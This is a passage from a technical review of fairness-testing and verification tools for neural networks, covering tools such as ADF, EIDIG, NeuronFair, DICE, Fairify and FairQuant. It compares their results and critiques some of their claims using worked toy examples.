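The seed-selection method from the previous section helps the gradient tools much less than it helped Aequitas. It raised ADF's average by 17% to 4,228 instances and EIDIG's by 38% to 4,285. The gains are smaller partly because the gradient tools already start from clustered records, 11.2% of which were discriminatory at the outset, nearly three times the share among random records. These tools can also turn an ordinary seed into a discriminatory one, so they depend less on good seeds. Still, the whole selection takes only 2.7 seconds on average. *FIPSER* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same stage through seed prioritization, which means deciding which seeds to search from first.

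Quan and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed budget between the phases by spreading 100,000 local steps over different numbers of starting points. ADF found 17,694 instances with 100 starting points and 1,000 steps around each, and 27,525 with 500 starting points and 200 steps around each. EIDIG and NeuronFair improved by similar proportions. The usual setting of 1,000 local steps per starting point, which ADF introduced and later papers copied, therefore looks wasteful. The comparison leaves out the effort of finding the extra starting points, which the researchers consider small.

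Their own tool, GRFT, does not use gradients. For each seed, it creates 100 random variants and evolves them with a genetic algorithm whose fitness measure is similar to ExpGA's. One seed can yield many discriminatory instances, whereas ADF and EIDIG stop at the first. The local phase then changes one random feature at a time by 1. On ordinarily trained networks, GRFT found an average of 358,843 instances in 68 seconds, while EIDIG found 145,420 in more than three hours. GRFT found the most instances in 14 of 16 cases, although Quan and colleagues write that it did so for every dataset and attribute. One exception was age in Bank Marketing, where GRFT found 138,389 instances and EIDIG found 257,761.

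They also combined the phases of different tools on Adult, with 1,000 seeds and 100 local steps per starting point.

| Global phase | Local phase | Instances found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | random | 13,079 | 1.8 |
| Genetic | EIDIG | 23,039 | 706 |
| Genetic | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,497 |
| EIDIG | random | 2,340 | 22 |
| NeuronFair | random | 1,944 | 29 |

For the same number of steps, gradients clearly improve the local phase. From the same kind of starting points, EIDIG's local search found 76% more discriminatory instances than random steps did. It also took almost 400 times as long, so a tester with a fixed amount of time would find more with random steps.

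Computing gradients cannot account for a factor of 400, because a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one. Quan and colleagues point to batching, since GRFT processes all its seeds together while the other tools process them one at a time. They also say that gradient guidance makes batching difficult. But standard deep learning software routinely computes gradients for whole batches, so a better implementation of ADF or EIDIG could probably close much of the gap.

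*FairLint-DL* (2026) still uses gradient search, in a tool that runs inside a code editor and searches in two phases. The global phase climbs the gradient of a score for how strongly the output depends on the protected attributes, so it looks for severe discrimination as well as milder cases. The tool trains a small proxy network of about 4,000 parameters and searches that, so it always has gradients to follow. A pair of inputs that reveals discrimination in the proxy may not do so in the model that will make the decisions, so the developer still has to run both inputs through that model.

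## Can a search look for the causes and severity of discrimination as well as its instances?

A count of discriminatory instances ignores how severe each one is. If a network gives a man a 51% chance of the favourable label and an otherwise identical woman 49%, the pair counts the same as one with 95% and 5%. A count also doesn't show the developer which part of the network to change. NeuronFair searches for causes by looking for the neurons that react most strongly to the protected attribute, and DICE measures severity by how many different outcomes one person could receive as the protected attributes vary.

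### Neurons that react to the protected attribute

NeuronFair takes real records and makes a twin of each by changing the protected attribute. For every neuron, it then averages the difference in activation between twins. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, with $N$ pairs, this is

$$z_l^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f_l^k(x_i) - f_l^k(x_i')\right|$$

where $f_l^k(x)$ is the neuron's activation for input $x$. In the toy network from the first section, the hidden neuron's activation differs between twins by 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 across the six income bands, so $z$ is 7/6. Like ExpGA's fitness score, this measure captures sensitivity to the attribute, whether or not the decision changes.

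The tool goes on as follows:

1. It rescales each $z$ to lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each layer, it plots the share of neurons above a threshold as the threshold rises from 0. It picks the layer with the largest area under this curve.
3. In that layer, it finds the threshold that equals the share of neurons above it, and labels those neurons "biased".
4. It searches for inputs that make the biased neurons respond differently to the two twins.

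The search has the usual global and local phases, but it follows the gradient of a new quantity. For one pair, this is

$$J = -\sum_k m_k\, f^k(x')\,\log f^k(x)$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the biased neurons and for a random 5% of the layer, and 0 for the rest. $J$ is large when a neuron is strongly active for $x'$ and nearly inactive for $x$. The tool redraws the random neurons every few steps to vary the search. Since the gradient starts at a hidden layer, the later layers cannot reduce it to zero. The formula is undefined when $f^k(x)$ is exactly 0, which is common in these networks, so an implementation has to adjust it.

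*NeuronFair* compares the tool with ADF and EIDIG on eight combinations of dataset and attribute. Five of them appear below.

| Dataset and attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
| Adult, age | 188,057 | 251,156 | 358,201 |
| German Credit, sex | 57,386 | 64,075 | 68,218 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 167,361 | 197,341 | 302,821 |
| COMPAS, race | 12,335 | 13,451 | 11,232 |

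Over all eight, NeuronFair found 71% more discriminatory instances than ADF and 41% more than EIDIG. The figure 57,386 appears twice, so one may be a copying error. Nearly all of the gain came from the global phase. With 1,000 generated inputs for the sex attribute in the Adult dataset, that phase found 261 instances with ADF, 404 with EIDIG and 864 with NeuronFair. In the local phase, 1,000 inputs around each shared seed yielded an average of 128 instances with ADF, 142 with EIDIG and 143 with NeuronFair.

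The paper also proposes the area under the curve as a measure of how much a network discriminates. Among versions of the same network, it gave the same ranking as the share of random inputs that were discriminatory. It is less reliable for comparing different networks. For sex, the area was larger on the Adult network than on the German Credit one (0.75 against 0.63), but the share of discriminatory random inputs was smaller (2.88% against 5.16%).

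### Discrimination in bits

Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced DICE. It runs one person through the network with every combination of protected values and sorts the resulting scores into classes. Two scores can share a class only if they differ by no more than 0.025. If $m$ combinations fall into $k$ classes of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$, the two measures of discrimination are

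$$Q_\infty = \log_2 k, \qquad Q_1 = \log_2 m - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n_i}{m}\log_2 n_i$$

$Q_\infty$, based on min-entropy, only counts the classes. $Q_1$, based on Shannon entropy, also depends on their sizes.

Suppose there are eight protected profiles, made up of two sexes and four age groups, and they fall into four classes of two. Identifying one profile out of eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Within a known class, it takes only 1 bit, because two profiles remain. The outcome therefore carries $3 - 1 = 2$ bits of protected information, which equals $Q_\infty = \log_2 4$.

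| How the eight profiles fall into classes | $Q_\infty$ | $Q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all separate | 3 | 3 |

DICE searches for inputs with a high $Q_\infty$, which gives full weight to a single profile that the network treats differently from the other seven.

These classes are bands of scores, but a decision depends on whether the score is above or below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions but share a class, so they carry 0 bits. Scores spread from 0.60 to 0.95 can carry several bits even though every profile gets approved. Bits measure how much the score depends on protected attributes, and that dependence is only loosely related to the harm done.

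Each round of the global phase aims to split the largest class. DICE picks two copies of the person from that class and, like ADF, changes the unprotected features whose gradients agree in sign. When the number of classes or the distance between them grows, DICE starts the local phase, which uses a general-purpose optimiser to try to widen the gap between the highest and lowest classes.

The researchers ran DICE for an hour on each of ten networks. On Adult, with 90 protected profiles, the largest number of classes for one person rose from 13.5 to 35.6, out of a possible 40. Only about six of the 230,593 generated inputs reached the maximum, which gives a developer a short list to start with. The generated inputs carried 4.05 bits by min-entropy, which must be an average because 35.6 classes come to 5.2 bits. Much of the 4.05 bits could come from age, since Adult's nine age groups could produce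 nine classes, or 3.2 bits, on a network that ignored sex and race.

DICE also found more instances of ordinary discrimination than competing tools. In 15 minutes on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, it found 79,000, compared with 21,600 for NeuronFair and 18,200 for ADF. The researchers attribute this to smoother feedback, because counting classes can show progress before any decision changes.

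### How bad the worst cases get

DICE constructs the worst input it can find but does not estimate how often a real applicant would encounter anything like it. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) estimates this using the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, such as the hottest day of a summer. For each record, it measures how much the predicted chance of the favourable outcome changes when only the protected attribute changes. It then fits a distribution to the 50 largest changes in each group. If the largest values are too erratic for a reliable fit, a generative model produces more records that resemble the real ones.

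The fitted distribution gives a "return level", the largest change to expect within a given number of decisions. In one network trained on the Adult dataset, recording black people as white raised their predicted chance of a high income by 3 percentage points on average, and the largest rise expected within 1,000 decisions was 42 points. Recording white people as black lowered their predicted chance by 4 points on average, and the largest expected rise was 14 points.

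The researchers then applied exponentiated gradient, a training method that balances accuracy against fairness. It reduced the network's average gap in error rates between the groups from 0.05 to 0.02. But the largest change expected in 2,000 decisions rose from 47 to 81 points for black people and from 16 to 95 for white people. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the method produces randomised yes-or-no decisions, which the researchers averaged over 100 runs, and such decisions change by larger amounts than probabilities do.

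The paper's main measure of severity, which subtracts one group's typical extreme from the other's, misses this deterioration. It went from 0.13 to −0.07, which looks like an improvement. By this measure, with a threshold of 0.05, the researchers found discrimination in 19 of 40 combinations of model and task, compared with 10 using averages. Four existing mitigation methods made the extremes worse in 35% of cases. Those figures cover only differences between groups, so they leave out models that treat a few people in both groups very badly. The return levels would reveal such models, but they are extrapolations, and nobody knows the true worst case to check them against.

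### From one person to a region

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) investigates what the worst-affected people have in common. Its tool, HyFair, counts the number $k$ of distinct outcomes one person can receive, treating scores as distinct if they differ by more than 5 points. The paper calls these groups of outcomes "clusters". A solver finds a first discriminatory pair, and then simulated annealing, a random search, looks for inputs with a higher $k$. It sometimes accepts an input with a lower $k$ to avoid getting stuck.

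They tested 20 networks trained on Adult or Bank Marketing. On six of the 12 Adult networks, the largest $k$ was 20, the maximum possible with 5-point bands. In those six, changing only a person's protected attributes could put their predicted chance of a high income anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100%.

HyFair describes the region around such a person by sampling 5,000 nearby inputs and training a decision tree to separate the 5% with the highest $k$ from the others. Each path through the tree is a rule a developer can read. One rule for a network trained on the Adult dataset covered people who worked no more than 64 hours a week, were not married to a civilian spouse and had capital gains of at most 11,000. It also set conditions on type of employer and country.

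A developer can have the system withhold a prediction whenever such a rule applies. On that network, this reduced the share of search inputs that were discriminatory from 87.7% to 37.6%, but the largest $k$ fell only from 19 to 18.2. The network's listed accuracy stayed the same, though someone still has to decide about the people who get no prediction. Retraining often lowered the number of discriminatory inputs but raised the largest $k$.

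The paper's certificates of fairness are somewhat suspect. Akash and colleagues left two Bank Marketing networks out of the search because their solver had certified both as fair, but in their own comparison, Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool, found discriminatory inputs in both.

### Severity scores in a code editor

*FairLint-DL* lets a developer compute several of these measures by right-clicking on a data file. The tool trains a proxy network, reports a severity score in bits and ranks the layers and neurons. This takes about 12 seconds if a trained network is already stored, and the first training adds 77 seconds.

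On Adult, the tool classed 96% of 500 test records as discriminatory because they scored above 0.1 bits. The paper interprets this to mean that the prediction changes for nearly everyone when the protected attributes change. Its formula does not support that reading:

$$-\sum_y \bar{P}(y \mid x)\log_2 \bar{P}(y \mid x)$$

$\bar{P}$ is the prediction averaged over all versions of the person. A network that gave everyone a 50% chance, whatever their sex or race, would get the maximum score of 1 bit. Any average between about 1.3% and 98.7% exceeds the 0.1-bit threshold. The score therefore mixes discrimination with ordinary uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions would leave only the part due to protected attributes.

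On German Credit, for example, all 200 test records counted as discriminatory, with a mean of 0.935 bits, because the network was unsure of its predictions. Its accuracy was 68.5%. The protected attributes made little difference, since the mean ratio of each person's lowest predicted chance to their highest was 0.94. On Adult the mean ratio was 0.58, which is much better evidence of discrimination than the 96%.

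### Do the identified neurons cause the discrimination?

NeuronFair labelled 24 of the 32 neurons in one layer of the Adult model as biased, which does not locate the source of discrimination very precisely. The discriminatory instances it found activated all 24, compared with 18 for EIDIG's and 15 for ADF's, but NeuronFair had searched for inputs that affect those neurons. The paper reports that setting such neurons to zero reduced discrimination but gives no figures.

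DICE provides better evidence because it intervenes on the neurons and measures the effect. It first picks the layer where activations differ most between protected profiles, relative to earlier layers. This was the second layer in seven of the ten networks. It then holds each neuron in that layer at a positive value ("on") or at 0 ("off") and compares the average number of classes. For six of the networks, the table shows the single-neuron change that reduced this average most.

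| Network | Neuron held | Classes before | Classes after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | off | 22.68 | 18.22 | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| COMPAS | on | 5.19 | 2.66 | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| German Credit | on | 5.05 | 3.53 | 100% | 95.6% |
| Bank Marketing | on | 5.95 | 3.16 | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| Heart disease | on | 6.91 | 6.59 | 96.0% | 91.6% |
| Student performance | on | 6.42 | 2.29 | 100% | 98.0% |

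One neuron can clearly have a large effect on how much the scores vary with protected attributes. The paper states that intervening on it lowers accuracy by less than 5 points, but this is not a finding, because DICE discards any intervention that lowers accuracy more. The real loss of accuracy may also be larger than the table suggests, because the researchers probably measured the 100% accuracy on German Credit using records the network had trained on.

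Losing even 3 points of accuracy can matter. About 76% of the Adult training records that *FairLint-DL* used are of people with low incomes, so a network that always predicted "low" would be right about 76% of the time. The loss of 3.2 points is roughly a quarter of the network's gain over that guess.

A fall in the number of classes also does not necessarily mean that decisions are fairer. Holding a neuron constant removes all the information it carried and can push everyone's scores towards 0 or 1, where they have less room to differ. The experiment did not count how many decisions still depended on protected attributes.

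In the toy network, switching off the only hidden neuron ends all discrimination because the lender then refuses everyone. Income and group membership both reach the decision through that neuron. A better repair would set the weight of 2 on group membership to 0 and leave the weight on income unchanged.

In larger networks too, the neurons behind discrimination seem to have other functions, since two repair methods have to balance fairness against performance. *FairNeuron* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for neurons that training for accuracy and training for fairness push in opposite directions, and selectively drops neurons to balance the two goals. *NeuFair* (2024) searches for sets of neurons to switch off, using a cost function that weighs fairness against usefulness.

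DICE's developers also suggest that a fault in the input layer points to biased training data and a fault in a hidden layer points to poor training. This inference is weak, because a network that learns biased labels perfectly will also store what it has learned in its hidden layers. Knowing where a fault is may still help with repair. *FairFLRep* (2025) argues that retraining may not correct the responsible neurons efficiently unless it includes an explicit fairness goal. But *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* warns that networks repaired by adjusting or isolating such neurons may still discriminate on inputs the repair did not sample.

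## How do symbolic methods find discriminatory cases or prove there are none?

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns. It collects the conditions that lead to a particular result and uses a solver to find values that meet them. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a short program that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$. The program computes $p = x - y$ if $x + y > 0$, and $p = x + 2y$ otherwise. It returns 1 if $p$ is positive and 0 if not.

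The tester first runs the program on $x = 2$, $y = 3$, which makes $x + y > 0$ true and $x - y > 0$ false. The tester then keeps the first condition and negates the second, and the solver returns $x = 3$, $y = 2$. Negating $x + y > 0$ leads to $x = -2$, $y = 1$, and one more negation gives $x = -2$, $y = 2$. These four runs cover all four paths through the program, whereas random inputs would often repeat a path.

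A solver can also look for a discriminatory pair directly. The toy network from the first section computes $h = \max(0,\ x + 2a - 3)$ and approves when $h$ is at least 1. The query asks for an income band $x$ that the network approves with $a = 1$ and refuses with $a = 0$:

$$\max(0,\ x - 1) \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\ x - 3) < 1$$

The left condition requires $x \ge 2$ and the right one $x < 4$. Since bands are whole numbers, the solutions are 2 and 3. The opposite query, for an applicant approved with $a = 0$ and refused with $a = 1$, requires $x \ge 4$ and $x < 2$, so it has no solution.

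If the developer changes the weight on $a$ from 2 to 0, the network computes $\max(0,\ x - 3)$ for both groups. Each query then requires both $x \ge 4$ and $x < 4$. No value satisfies both conditions, which proves that the network never discriminates by $a$.

If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, which proves that the network discriminates. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved that the network is fair. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. Testing can also find counterexamples, but finding none proves fairness only if the tests covered the whole domain.

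### A decision tree in place of the program

Agarwal and colleagues wanted a tool that would work without access to the model's internals, so it had no program path to read. Their tool, SG, uses the explanation method LIME to approximate the model around one input and builds a decision tree from the result. The conditions on the input's path through the tree replace the program's conditions, and each has a confidence score. *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019) presents the same combination of techniques. SG works as follows:

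1. It takes seeds in turn from four clusters of training records, as ADF does, and tries every combination of protected values on each seed.
2. If the input is discriminatory, SG starts a local search. It negates one unprotected condition with a confidence below 0.2, keeps the others, and solves for a new input. Conditions with low confidence probably matter little to the decision, so the new input is likely to be discriminatory too.
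3. SG also runs a global search. It negates a condition with a confidence of at least 0.3, keeps the conditions above it in the tree and drops those below, so as to reach a different part of the domain.
4. It ranks the new inputs and repeats the process, giving priority to the local search, then to fresh seeds, and last to the global search.

The researchers compared SG with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and attribute, after removing Themis's duplicate inputs. On average, 30.3% of the inputs SG generated were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% for Themis. All the models were logistic regressions, which are linear, so these figures do not show how SG performs on neural networks. Zhang and colleagues found that SG was slower than ADF on neural networks.

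Of the 3,638 discriminatory instances that SG found, 3,575 came from the local search, 59 were seeds and only 4 came from the global search. On one version of the census data, SG generated 999 inputs from a single record, and 608 of them were discriminatory. The global search found so few partly because it had low priority, but it also did poorly when the researchers put it first and switched off the local search. For age in German Credit, 1.8% of the inputs it then generated were discriminatory, compared with 7% of ordinary training records. SG's advantage over Themis therefore comes mainly from searching near known cases, as Aequitas does. This works well on a linear rule, where discriminatory inputs form a strip.

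Errors in the tree can send the search to the wrong place. Suppose SG starts from an applicant in band 5 of the toy network and the tree wrongly puts the cut-off for approval at band 2. Negating "income of at least 2" leads to bands 0 and 1, where the network refuses everyone, so the search skips the discriminatory bands. Even with a correct tree, negating "income of at least 4" allows any band from 0 to 3, and the solver may return band 0 because SG requires only an input on a different path, not a discriminatory pair.

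The trees also change from one input to the next, because LIME builds a new explanation for each input. The same region can then appear under different conditions, and SG may search it twice. These errors waste time and make SG miss discriminatory cases, but they cause no false alarms, since SG checks every input on the real model.

### Solving over a surrogate model

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) introduces fairCheck, a tool that uses a solver to search directly for a discriminatory pair. It trains a surrogate, such as a decision tree, on the tested model's decisions, translates the surrogate into constraints, and solves for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes but get different decisions. MLCheck, a later tool from the same group, lets the user specify other properties to test and can also use a neural network as the surrogate.

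A surrogate can show discrimination that the real network doesn't have, or miss discrimination that it does. Suppose a surrogate for the toy network approves group 1 from band 1 upwards, while the real network approves it only from band 2. The solver might return band 1 as a discriminatory case, but the real network refuses both applicants there. To catch such false alarms, the tool has to run every counterexample on the real model. It can then add each false alarm to the surrogate's training data and retrain the surrogate.

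Now suppose that the surrogate approves everyone from band 4 upwards, whatever their group. The solver would correctly prove that the surrogate is fair, yet the real network discriminates in bands 2 and 3. No single run can check whether the proof holds for the real network. It would hold only if the two models agreed about every pair, and proving that is as hard as the original problem.

Solvers also tend to return similar solutions. Akash and colleagues observed that Z3, a widely used SMT solver, often returns counterexamples from almost the same region. Two later tools diversify the solutions. VBT-CT uses combinatorial testing to make them cover many combinations of feature values. VBT-X adds random constraints, for example that a certain set of bits in the encoded input must contain an odd number of ones. Each such constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, wherever they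 lie, so the solver has to pick from a random subset.

In *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024), Zhao, Toda and Kitamura present AFT, which uses a surrogate to estimate where discrimination is likely and generates test inputs there. AFT found no discriminatory inputs on LSAC in the earlier comparison with random sampling. Such inputs may have been rare in LSAC, and the surrogate may have missed the small regions containing them, so AFT did not search there.

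### Why neural networks are hard to solve

A proof about the real network requires constraints that describe the network itself. Most of the networks in these studies use the function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU. It has two cases: the neuron is "off" and outputs 0, or it is "on" and outputs $z$. Each case is linear and easy to solve, but the solver may have to consider every combination of cases. For the toy network, the query about an applicant approved with $a = 1$ and refused with $a = 0$ splits up like this:

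| Neuron when $a = 1$ | Neuron when $a = 0$ | What the query requires | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $3 < x < 4$ | none in whole numbers |
| on | off | $2 \le x \le 3$ | 2 and 3 |
| off | on or off | approval with $h = 0$ | none |

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, and a fairness query needs two copies of the network. With 300 hidden neurons, one copy has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of these are impossible, and a solver can rule out many at once, but the work still tends to grow very quickly with the number of neurons. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) gave the solver Z3 up to 30 hours for each of 25 networks, and it settled only one.

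Proofs are much rarer in the results than counterexamples, because a proof must show that no pattern has a solution, while a counterexample needs only one pattern that does.

### Splitting the domain and removing neurons

Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, divides the input domain into boxes, which makes the problem smaller because many neurons are always on or always off within a box. In bands 0 and 1 of the toy network, $x + 2a - 3$ lies between $-3$ and 0, so the neuron is always off and the network refuses everyone. In bands 4 and 5 it lies between 1 and 4, so the neuron is always on and the network approves everyone. The solver only has to check bands 2 and 3.

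Fairify calculates such ranges for every hidden neuron, removes the neurons that are always off, and runs Z3 on the smaller network for up to 100 seconds per box. If Z3 reaches no answer, Fairify also removes some neurons that never switched on in 1,000 simulated runs and runs Z3 for another 100 seconds. Those neurons might still switch on for other inputs, so a proof obtained this way covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original, so that the proof applies to the model in use.

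Fairify had 30 minutes to check each of 25 networks with between 9 and 300 hidden neurons. It found a counterexample in 19 and left 6 undecided. The paper counts the 19 as "verified", but each counterexample shows that the network discriminates. Fairify did not prove any network fair throughout its domain.

Fairify proved parts of some domains fair. On one German Credit network with 10 hidden neurons, it proved 199 of 201 boxes fair and found counterexamples in the other two. On a Bank Marketing network with 18 hidden neurons, it proved 354 of 510 boxes fair. The Adult domain was much harder. It had 16,000 boxes, and Fairify never got through more than 4.6% of them in the time allowed. On the network with 200 hidden neurons, it tried eight boxes and solved none.

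Fairify stops checking a box once it finds one discriminatory pair, so it doesn't determine whether the rest of the box is discriminatory.

### How much of the domain is fair?

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) estimates the share of the input domain on which a network is fair. It calculates a range for the network's output over a whole box of inputs, once for each group, instead of solving each case exactly. Three boxes are enough for the toy network.

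| Income bands | Range of $h$ when $a = 0$ | Range of $h$ when $a = 1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | refuses both groups: fair |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 to 2 | refuses one group, approves the other: discriminatory |
| 4 and 5 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | approves both groups: fair |

The calculation proves two thirds of the domain fair and one third discriminatory. The discriminatory share equals the network's causal discrimination score. In general, if $C$ is the share proved fair and $F$ the share proved discriminatory, then

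$$F \le \text{causal discrimination score} \le 1 - C$$

In larger networks, the calculated ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both output $x$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 5, simple range arithmetic gives $-5$ to 5. FairQuant avoids this error by keeping formulas in terms of the inputs, but it still has to approximate any neuron that is on in one part of a box and off in another. A range that is too wide can leave a box undecided but cannot produce a false proof.

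When a box is undecided, FairQuant halves it along one feature and tries again. It picks the feature with the largest product of gradient and range, since that feature can change the output most. It stops after 20 halvings, when a box covers about a millionth of the domain. From the 15th halving on, it also draws up to ten random inputs from each undecided box and stops splitting the box if one of them is discriminatory.

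Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including the 25 from Fairify, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved discriminatory | Undecided | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 seconds |
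| Adult, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 1.8–2.7% | 0% | 0.01–101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none of them is entirely fair. In the same comparison, Fairify found counterexamples in 20 of them, and for every Adult network it proved less than 1% of the domain fair. The networks for the first three datasets contain discriminatory cases even though their figures for "proved discriminatory" are zero. A box counts towards that figure only if every pair in it is discriminatory, and FairQuant usually stops splitting before it has isolated such a box.

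FairQuant's exact COMPAS results for a network of 10,000 neurons are weaker evidence of scalability than they appear, because the input domain was tiny. On one network, 17 counterexamples made up 2.72% of the domain, and on another, 11 made up 1.76%. All seven results are consistent with a domain of about 624 pairs. A computer could run every pair through the largest network in about a second, whereas FairQuant took 101 seconds.

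The results on the Adult dataset show more clearly how the method scales. The shares proved fair were lowest, at 19% and 25%, for the networks with 128 and 200 hidden neurons. Du and Chen's network from the first section is larger, with 736 hidden neurons.

These bounds are also a poor measure of how common discrimination is. For the Adult network with 128 hidden neurons, they place the causal discrimination score between almost 0 and 81%, while about 660 random draws would estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. But FairQuant guarantees that 19% of that network's domain is free of discrimination, which random draws cannot do for any region. Kim and colleagues note that splitting the boxes further would reduce the undecided share.

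### Combining concrete runs with a solver

Concolic testing, short for "concrete and symbolic", runs the network on an actual input and records whether each neuron is on or off as a condition on the input variables. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* applies this in a tool called PyFair. In the paper's demonstration network, one neuron receives $x - y$. When $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 5, this is $-5$ and the neuron is off. The solver then looks for an input that meets the opposite condition, $x > y$, which would switch the neuron on.

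PyCT checks for discrimination one person at a time. It fixes the person's unprotected features and treats only the protected attribute as unknown, so it cannot prove anything about other people. PyFair joins two copies of the network that receive the same unprotected features but separate protected attributes. The joint network outputs 1 when the two decisions differ, and PyFair searches for an input that produces a 1.

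On the demonstration network, PyFair found a discriminatory pair in the seventh round. The researchers then set the protected attribute's weights to zero, and PyFair explored every path in 12 rounds, proving the altered network fair.

The table shows the results for whole networks alongside those of the other tools. "Undecided" includes searches that ended without a find.

| Tool | Networks | Hidden neurons | Time | Counterexample found | Proved fair | Undecided |
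|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify | 25 | 9–300 | 30-minute limit | 19 | 0 | 6 |
| FairQuant | 32 | 9–10,000 | 30-minute limit | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| PyCT | 25 | 9–300 | up to 17 hours | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| PyFair, several protected attributes | 17 | 9–200 | up to 11 hours | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| PyFair, networks altered to be fair | 5 | 9–124 | 30-minute limit | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The two networks that PyFair proved fair had 9 and 10 hidden neurons. The proof for the 9-neuron network took 1,798 seconds, just under the 1,800-second limit. Neither proof was necessary, because the zero weights already showed that the protected attribute had no effect. The paper presents these networks as a check on the method, not as typical fair models.

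The solver was more useful for finding rare cases. For four Bank Marketing networks, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 records, changed each customer's age at random, and measured a discrimination rate of 0%. PyCT still found a discriminatory pair for each network, though the records in such a pair might not resemble real customers.

### What a proof covers

A proof applies to the network as the constraints describe it. PyFair's constraints use exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its calculations, so an input very close to the decision boundary could get a different result in practice. The constraints also have to describe the domain correctly. If a tool treated income bands as continuous, it could report band 3.5 as a counterexample even though no such band exists. A domain that is too wide causes such false alarms but no false proofs, while one that is too narrow is more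 dangerous because the proof does not cover people outside it. Fairify takes its limits from the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week in Adult.

An unfinished search is also easy to mistake for a proof. This may have happened with the two Bank Marketing networks that HyFair, a tool by Akash and colleagues, certified as fair. Fairify, PyCT and FairQuant all found counterexamples in both networks, and FairQuant found 5,135 in one and 7,017 in the other. HyFair represents each ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1, then uses an optimiser with a time limit of 100 seconds to find the largest difference between the two copies' outputs. If the optimiser ran out of time on these networks, the result should have been "undecided".

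*NNV3* (2026) has a narrower goal and certifies fairness for one person at a time. On Adult, it verified 87 to 89% of the people tested when only the protected attribute could change, in under 0.8 seconds each. If that attribute has only two values, however, comparing the model's predictions for both gives the same answer. The certificates are more informative when the other features may also vary slightly, because they then cover a whole region around the person. The share of people verified falls as that region grows. It fell less for the larger of the two networks tested, but that network took much longer to verify.

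General-purpose verifiers cannot easily prove that a network is fair. Most prove that small changes to one input leave the decision unchanged. Extending that proof to the whole domain would mean proving that everyone gets the same decision. Kim and colleagues tried a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, on two joined copies of a network. It found counterexamples within seconds but could not report how much of the domain was fair.

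Splitting a domain and bounding the output in each part can also work for group disparity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Boetius and colleagues that calculates upper and lower bounds on the probabilities used in group fairness measures. Such a calculation has to account for how common each kind of person is, which a search for a single discriminatory pair can ignore.

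## How do tools search for disparity between groups and subgroups?

A search for group disparity looks for a group of people, such as women over 60, whose rate of favourable outcomes or errors differs from other people's, rather than for a discriminatory pair. To check one group, the tester has to run the model on many people in it and many outside it, and even then can only estimate the difference.

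There are also many descriptions to try. Suppose a dataset has five protected attributes with four values each. For each attribute, a description can name one of the four values or leave the attribute unspecified, so there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ descriptions. One specifies nothing and covers everyone, which leaves 3,124 subgroups. The table shows their sizes in a dataset of 10,000 people, if all values are equally common and the attributes are independent.

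| Attributes specified | Number of subgroups | People in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 160 | 625 |
| 3 | 640 | 156 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 39 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10 |

Almost three quarters of the subgroups have fewer than 40 members. If a model approves about half of 39 people, the margin of error on that rate is 16 percentage points at 95% confidence.

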